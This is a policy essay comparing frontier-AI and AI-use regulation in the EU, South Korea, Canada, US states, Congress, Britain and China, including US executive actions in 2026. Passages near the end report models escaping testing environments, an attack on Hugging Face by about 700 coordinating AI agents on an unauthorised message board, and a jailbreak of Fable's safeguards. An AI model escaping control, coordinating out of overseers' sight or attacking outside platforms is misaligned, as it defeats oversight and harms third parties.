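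The frontier rules may have had little to regulate at first. When the law took effect, officials said they knew of no model that qualified. Besides meeting the threshold, a model must satisfy other conditions, including having a broad and serious potential effect on people's safety or rights. In this respect the Act resembles the conditional rules Karnofsky recommended, although its trigger relies heavily on a model's size.

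Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, criticised the rules on uses, objecting that the "users" the law protects are often hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI, not the people affected by it. In the hiring example, the software firm would have duties, but the retailer would probably count as a user and have very few. The EU's law will regulate both companies once its hiring rules apply.

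South Korea could start both kinds of regulation on the same day largely because its law required so little. It did not have to wait for dozens of standards or for 27 governments to appoint authorities, and companies had little reason to fight a maximum fine of $20,000. South Korea's experience cannot yet show whether one ministry could enforce strict hiring rules and strict frontier rules together.

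### Canada lost both

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses. Like the EU's original proposal, the act was written before ChatGPT and focused on the uses of AI. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later. Critics complained that the government was asking Parliament to approve a law without knowing what it would cover.

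In autumn 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have combined both kinds of regulation in the bill. They named seven types of high-impact system, including those used in employment, health care and policing, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. The parliamentary committee studying the bill heard Jeremie Harris compare regulating general-purpose systems use by use to whac-a-mole.

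The committee began going through C-27 clause by clause in April 2024, but disagreements over the privacy provisions slowed it. It had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. Canada was left with the voluntary code of conduct for generative AI that the government had launched in September 2023.

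Even if the bill had passed, its duties would not have begun soon, because the government expected to need about two years after adoption to consult on and write the detailed regulations.

Canada combined its AI rules in one bill with a privacy law, and the government had no majority in Parliament. The bill might have failed even without rules for general-purpose models. A short, separate bill on AI in hiring might have had a better chance, but it would have needed time in the same crowded parliamentary schedule.

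### What joint adoption changed

Legislators in Europe and Canada combined the two kinds of regulation partly because they worked slowly. Both governments began with uses and added general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. If either legislature had finished by mid-2022, it would have regulated uses first and decided separately about frontier models later. A slow legislature can therefore produce a more complete law, but only if the bill passes.

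Combining the two in one law exposed each set of rules to opposition to the other. In 2023 the EU nearly lost its protections for job applicants because of an unrelated dispute over foundation models. Canada's rules on both subjects depended on the outcome of an argument about privacy. South Korea avoided this problem, but it may have done so partly by accepting light penalties.

The EU's delay in regulating high-risk uses has more to do with its unusual dependence on European standards bodies and national governments than with adopting the rules for uses and models together. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the model chapter, and member states would have had to appoint authorities under a separate hiring law too. A country with a single labour regulator and a narrow hiring law might not have the same trouble.

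The three cases also provide more evidence about passing laws than about reducing harm. The EU has not yet applied its main hiring rules, South Korea has promised not to fine anyone in the first year, and Canada has no law to evaluate. None of the three governments has yet enforced strict duties on both employers' tools and frontier models at the same time.

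## What happened where they were regulated separately?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on AI uses and vetoed SB 1047, which covered frontier development. If the legislature had put both subjects in one act, as the EU did, he would have had to sign or veto all of it. Other American states also wrote separate laws, and Congress is now considering frontier bills that would leave most rules on AI uses to the states.

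### What California's governor objected to

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, take reasonable care to prevent it from causing a catastrophe, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

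In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and would apply the same strict rules whether the model was making critical decisions or performing "the most basic functions".

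Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how a model is used applies better to hiring tools than to the harms the bill addressed. Someone who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need a system built for a high-risk use, because a general chatbot might be enough. His complaint that the bill covered only the largest models is stronger, and the cheap reasoning models released a few months later supported it. But that is a reason to cover more models, and Newsom also feared that the bill would hold back innovation.

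Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he wanted any state law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. He did not say what evidence would justify acting before a disaster. In a statement published by the California Senate, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

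Newsom defended his veto of SB 1047 by pointing to the bills he signed on AI uses. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) reports that he signed 18 AI bills that autumn, and he described more than a dozen as regulating "specific, known risks". These bills allowed him to reject SB 1047 without seeming to leave AI unregulated. He might have vetoed it without them, since much of the technology industry opposed it and he had other reasons to do so.

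Some of the bills he signed also regulated developers. AB 2013 requires them to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires large providers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce. Neither law covers catastrophic risks, but they show that a legislature can start regulating developers before it adopts a frontier law.

### A lighter bill, one year later

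The California report's interim advice to legislators in March 2025 included having a third party evaluate models, according to KALW. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the advice on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports but left out third-party evaluation. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they handle specified dangers, according to a summary by the California Assembly. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Developers must report a critical incident to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025). The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

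Large developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders see little evidence of whether a company is keeping its published promises. From 2027 the state must publish anonymised information about the incidents.

SB 53 has no outside audit or shutdown requirement and no duty to take reasonable care, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. The July version let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer (California Assembly, 2025). The final law instead has a state department recommend changes to the legislature, so an outdated definition will take longer to correct. Legislators amended the bill to meet its opponents' concerns,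 according to the September analysis.

Newsom probably signed SB 53 more because of these changes than because he had changed his mind. The law uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue limit means the main duties apply to even fewer developers. Like SB 1047, it applies regardless of whether a model is used for critical decisions. Newsom had criticised both features in SB 1047, but SB 53's duties were much lighter. He could also cite the expert report as evidence, and Anthropic, whose support for SB 1047 had been lukewarm, endorsed SB 53.

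### The missing rules return

In 2026 Newsom signed two more laws on outside checks. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI models and systems. Its sponsor, Sen. McNerney, says it carries out one of the expert panel's main recommendations, which SB 53 had left out. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

In September, amid alarm over AI models that had escaped their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. They would go beyond SB 1047 in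 several ways.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes a plan and must take reasonable care | Developer writes, publishes and follows a framework | State sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | None | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Developer must have a shutdown plan, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
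| AI that designs its own successors | No specific rule | No specific rule | State can cap its development and use |

Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed private regulators for AI in 2023, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. The recommendations aren't law. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers.

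### New York narrows its law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became less strict before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it.

New York's amended act follows California's SB 53 closely and drops the ban on risky releases. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. It remains stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

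Both states' bills fit a pattern described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS. The strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Staying close to industry practice made frontier regulation easier to adopt, but it also means that the first laws mostly require leading developers to keep doing what they had already promised. Illinois has since gone further by requiring third-party audits from 2028.

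### Colorado's law never took effect

Colorado started with a broad law on uses. Its 2024 act covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. In the example of the three firms, both the software firm and the retailer would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. The retailer would also have had to tell applicants about the tool, assess its impact and give rejected applicants a way to appeal.

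Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it until 30 June 2026. The federal government joined a lawsuit against the act, and in 2026 the legislature replaced it before that date. Colorado hasn't enacted a frontier model law.

The long gap between the law's passage and its effective date was supposed to give companies time to prepare and legislators time to fix mistakes. It also gave opponents two years to attack a law that had not yet protected anyone. A narrower Colorado law did better. In 2021 the state banned insurers from using data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and its insurance regulator issued detailed rules, starting with life insurers in 2023. That regulator already knew the industry, whereas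 the 2024 act would have had the attorney general oversee employers, banks, landlords and hospitals.

### The federal order against state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws on both uses and development. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and he threatened some states' broadband funding. In the order, he cited Colorado's act as an example of what was wrong with state regulation.

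The order also called for a federal law to displace state AI laws, with some exceptions. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* lists the exceptions as child safety, data centre infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI and other topics to be determined. Josh Becker, a California state senator, could not tell whether his law on companion chatbots would be exempt, because only part of it concerned children.

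Lawyers expected challenges to the order because overriding state laws is a matter for Congress. SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, but the order increased the pressure on Congress to decide which AI rules should be federal.

### Congress turns to the frontier

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules. For three years it would also have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while still letting states regulate how people use or deploy them.

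Some rules on development also help people regulate uses, so this division is less clear than it looks. Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data. If it had, a state could have kept its hiring law but lost a source of information about the model inside the hiring tool.

Safety groups objected mainly to the loss of state frontier laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

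The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. They introduced the revised bill in late July as the FRONTIER Act. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed it.

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Companies in each row of the table must also meet the duties in the rows above.

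| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent organisation for continuous assessment |

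The bill combines a compute threshold with the kind of spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It counts the spending of affiliated companies over the previous 36 months, which would make it harder for a company to avoid the duties by splitting into subsidiaries.

The annual audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Rep. Lori Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar the developer from making the auditor's payment depend on the result. The independent organisation would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate. The bill calls them adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could easily disagree, since neither the benefits nor the risk can be measured well.

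The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could suspend it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. This is a practical way to act on incomplete evidence, because the government could stop a model quickly but would need a stronger case to keep it off the market.

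The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. It targeted the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would have kept their laws on AI uses and on protecting children, and AB 2013 would probably have survived because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

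### From a ceiling to a floor

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

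The senators' bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether state laws on AI uses would survive. That month a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The coalition argued in its letter, published by ARI (2026), that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

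Others still wanted a single national standard. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had issued her own frontier framework by early October. In a response for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it preempted state laws. He called a patchwork of rules costly and confusing.

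By December the leading bills had moved the other way. On 19 November Trahan's fellow Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The three representatives have since published a full discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three bills preempts stronger state laws.

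| Proposal | Power over frontier models | State laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Published safety frameworks and fines | Preempts laws on development for three years but leaves laws on use | The FRONTIER Act has replaced its main frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Audits, independent assessment and emergency orders | Preempts rules on catastrophic risk but leaves laws on use | Trahan has revised it |
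| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care and power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws, to an unclear extent | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent assessment and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Allows stronger state laws | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before any advanced model's release | Allows stronger state laws | Introduced in the Senate |
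| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, binding standards and limits on the pace of development | Allows stronger state laws | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these proposals. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require developers to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit would. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

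Dropping preemption may make a bill harder to pass, because a single national standard was part of what the July bill offered companies and Republicans. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though the two are still talking. Some Republicans value state laws too. Maloy, for example, welcomed the SAFE AI Act partly because it would leave Utah free to set its own safeguards.

Congress has passed none of these bills. Its current term ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

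### Britain and China

The United Kingdom started with uses and relied on existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper asked them to apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, in fields such as medicine and finance. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the start of 2026. The AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with their developers. Ministers set up the institute in 2023 because of concern about frontier models, so it didn't grow out of the sector regulators' work. The institute gives Britain expertise that a frontier law would need, but it may also make such a law seem less urgent.

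China began with particular applications. It regulated recommendation algorithms from March 2022, synthetic media from January 2023 and public generative AI services from August 2023. The first rules created a register of algorithms that the later ones also used. Providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment, so rules for public services have gradually led officials to examine the underlying models. The assessments mainly concern the content a model might produce for the public, including prohibited political content. A national standards committee discussed weapons and loss of control in a voluntary 2025 safety framework, but at the start of 2026 China still had no binding law on catastrophic risks comparable to SB 53.

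### Did the first stage help?

China is the clearest example of one stage building on another, because its regulators reused the same register. But they mostly moved from regulating one kind of service offered to the public to regulating another, so China is much weaker evidence that rules on uses lead to rules on catastrophic risks.

California regulated uses first, but those laws had no obvious role in passing SB 53. That law grew out of SB 1047's failure, the expert report and companies' own safety policies. Illinois also regulated uses first, adopting a law on AI in employment in 2024 and a frontier law in 2026. Both states are large and willing to regulate technology, which could explain why they passed both kinds of law even if one didn't lead to the other.

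Early frontier laws seem to have helped later ones more. In May, the office of the Governor of California (2026) said that other states had modelled laws on SB 53. The office has a reason to take credit, but the American Enterprise Institute also describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as all based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act uses the same elements and California's compute threshold. Congress could copy rules that states had already written, though few had been in force long enough to show whether they worked.

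State frontier laws also gave companies a reason to want a federal one. In Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, which announced the July bill, the sponsors promised a single standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. The early state laws thus increased support for federal regulation but also became a target for preemption. If the July version had passed, they would have led to a stronger national law that stopped states from adding to it.

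Another likely cause of the move towards stricter rules in 2026 is the dozens of incidents, cited by Newsom's office, in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. SB 53 may have helped officials understand such incidents, and the emergency office that receives reports under the law advised on the November recommendations. But the incidents also alarmed legislators in Washington, where there was no earlier frontier law.

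Colorado's experience suggests that a broad law on uses can make other AI laws more vulnerable. The White House used the state's act to argue against state AI regulation, including frontier laws that had nothing to do with discrimination. The administration might well have attacked those laws anyway, and Congress had considered a moratorium on state AI laws before the White House issued its order. Still, putting frontier rules in separate bills did not fully protect them from a dispute about uses.

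Regulating frontier models separately let California begin enforcing a frontier law in January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could fine model developers. California was able to start earlier partly because its law requires less, letting developers write the safety frameworks they must follow.

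## How did the United States handle more capable models in 2026 without a federal frontier law?

When models with serious hacking abilities arrived in 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier law, so the federal government had to respond with its existing powers. California's frontier law requires developers to report on their models but does not let the state block a release. The year is therefore a fair but messy test of the view that a government can wait for proof of a dangerous capability before acting.

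### From Mythos to the June order

Criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far stronger hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's later actions to that announcement. AI companies limited access to their latest models before the government acted, so for several weeks the public depended on the companies' caution.

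In late May, the White House abruptly postponed an executive order after inviting leading AI executives to watch President Trump sign it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, explains that the draft would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. On 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order that limited this access to 30 days.

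The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) said in a one-page summary that the order was a response to new models that could find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joined would let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing.

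The order created a capability trigger like those Karnofsky proposed, but it is weak because the threshold is secret, covers only hacking, and imposes no duty on developers whose models meet it. Three days after the signing, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order provided the framework for a workable system but that Trump had failed to make it mandatory. A week later, the government used compulsion anyway under a different law.

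### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, describes Fable as a version of the new Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in hacking, biology and AI research. If a user asked a question that Fable was not allowed to answer, another Anthropic model answered it, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

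At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this included foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees, and that it had to turn the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It had ninety minutes to do so, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy later filed to obtain the government's records. A software firm that had built its CV-ranking tool on Fable 5 would have needed another model that evening.

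The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product.

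Most of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already publicly known. Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

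If that is right, the marginal risk was small, and by the standard Andreessen Horowitz's Martin Casado set for new AI rules, the government should have left Fable alone. But a trick that exposes minor flaws in one program might expose serious ones in another. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.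 In export control, diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it.

Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks, according to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026). In his earlier letter, he mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made the models safer or mainly promised to cooperate.

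### OpenAI agrees to wait

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also objected, in a statement quoted by the blogger sacredloopjason in *The Gate With No Test Suite*, that the process kept powerful tools from cyber defenders who needed them. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after the announcement.

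Officials recalled Anthropic's model after its public release because of a reported weakness, but they asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 without waiting for a confirmed capability. That request may have been easier to make two weeks after they shut down a competitor's best models. The Center for American Progress considers the export controls an implicit threat to every frontier developer, although OpenAI might have agreed to the delay without a threat.

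### A framework that outsiders can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time, as a seven-page document dated 31 July, but declined to publish it. They explained it to a few companies at a meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), based on accounts from people briefed at the White House, describes the main contents. The framework covers models that are closed (kept on the developer's own servers), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the government's review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

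The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. The administration was considering whether to extend it to them, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The economic models imply that this exclusion is backwards, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that export controls have the same gap.

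Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A review at that stage comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test. According to Protect Democracy, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack.

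Keeping a hacking test secret is reasonable because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it and attackers could learn from it. Protect Democracy accepted this and asked only for the unclassified rules, the participants' names and the legal basis. The government refused on 30 October and withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite reaching an agreement with the group in September.

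The government cited exemptions for the framework, including one that protects classified information. Yet in August a White House official had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but added that this didn't mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. The government may have classified part of the text later, or the official may have been wrong.

Secrecy can also weaken a voluntary scheme. People in the industry told Semafor that companies officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it. The public had already lost another source of information in June, when officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo.

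### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord is voluntary, though *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes it as morally binding and notes that it left open the possibility of legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

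The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, each company is to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that reviews by the companies' boards are also due in January. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

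The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before they settle the standards. An experienced auditor could help write good standards. But a company might also choose a lenient auditor and then agree on lax standards, and the Accord gives the government no way to punish it for doing so.

### Was this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these measures add up to a licensing regime. Adam Conner, its vice president for technology policy, concedes that no single step created one, but says the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He repeated the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), where he asked which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

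Conner is a critic of the president, but some free-market analysts agree with him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Form | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Calls for voluntary access before release | Executive order | The order, but not the capability threshold |
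| 12 June | Forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Export-control directive | Anthropic's account of it |
| 26 June | Has OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 | Request | OpenAI's announcement |
| 31 July | Completes the review framework | Voluntary scheme | Leaked details |
| 29 September | Agrees safety promises with six companies | Voluntary accord | The main promises |
| 3 December | Sets deadlines for those promises | Agreement with the companies | The dates |

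Conner calls the export controls a stark contradiction of Trump's statement that the June order did not authorise licensing. Legally, the contradiction is weaker than it looks. Trump's disclaimer applied only to the part of the order about frontier models. Elsewhere he preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers to impose the controls.

In practice, Conner has a point. For more than two weeks Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use its models, and OpenAI waited for clearance before its broad launch. But an ordinary licensing system requires every company to apply and specifies what they must show. The events of June look more like an occasional veto, which burdens most developers less but is much easier to use unfairly.

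### The case that waiting worked

The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's public release. Six months later, Congress was still revising its frontier bills. Neither the European Commission nor California had the power in June to do what the Commerce Department did.

Waiting also let officials respond to a danger that had appeared rather than one legislators had guessed at. A law written in early 2025, when the evidence on AI-enabled hacking was still unclear, might have required elaborate tests for some other danger and none for hacking.

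The government gave defenders access to Mythos 5 before it allowed general access, so they had time to find and repair flaws. It lifted the restrictions after 18 days, whereas a bad statute can last for years.

### The case for legislating first

The government could act without a new law only because Congress had already passed the 2018 Act, which fitted the problem badly. The directive's terms cut off a French security researcher but not an American criminal, who lost access only because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. The shutdown also took the models away from defenders, and Axios reports that this weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world.

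The directive worked partly because the model's developer was an American company that ran the model on its own servers and obeyed at once. The same directive would have achieved nothing if a Chinese company had published a similar model. The framework has the same weakness because it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", as a person familiar with the discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

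The recall also exposed a lack of agreed standards. Anthropic says the US government was among those testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, which is the kind of early access the June order sought. Officials still ordered the model's withdrawal three days after the launch. Neither side had a published rule for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model must be withdrawn. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to every company would halt almost all new frontier models.

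A statute could also have given the company a way to challenge the decision. Four days before the recall, Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had warned that the June order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Favouritism was a plausible risk, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court after labelling it a "supply chain risk" in February. That doesn't prove officials acted out of spite, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same. But outsiders can't tell an honest decision from a vindictive one if the government won't publish its reasons.

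Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It wrote this just after losing access to its best products, but it had supported similar powers before.

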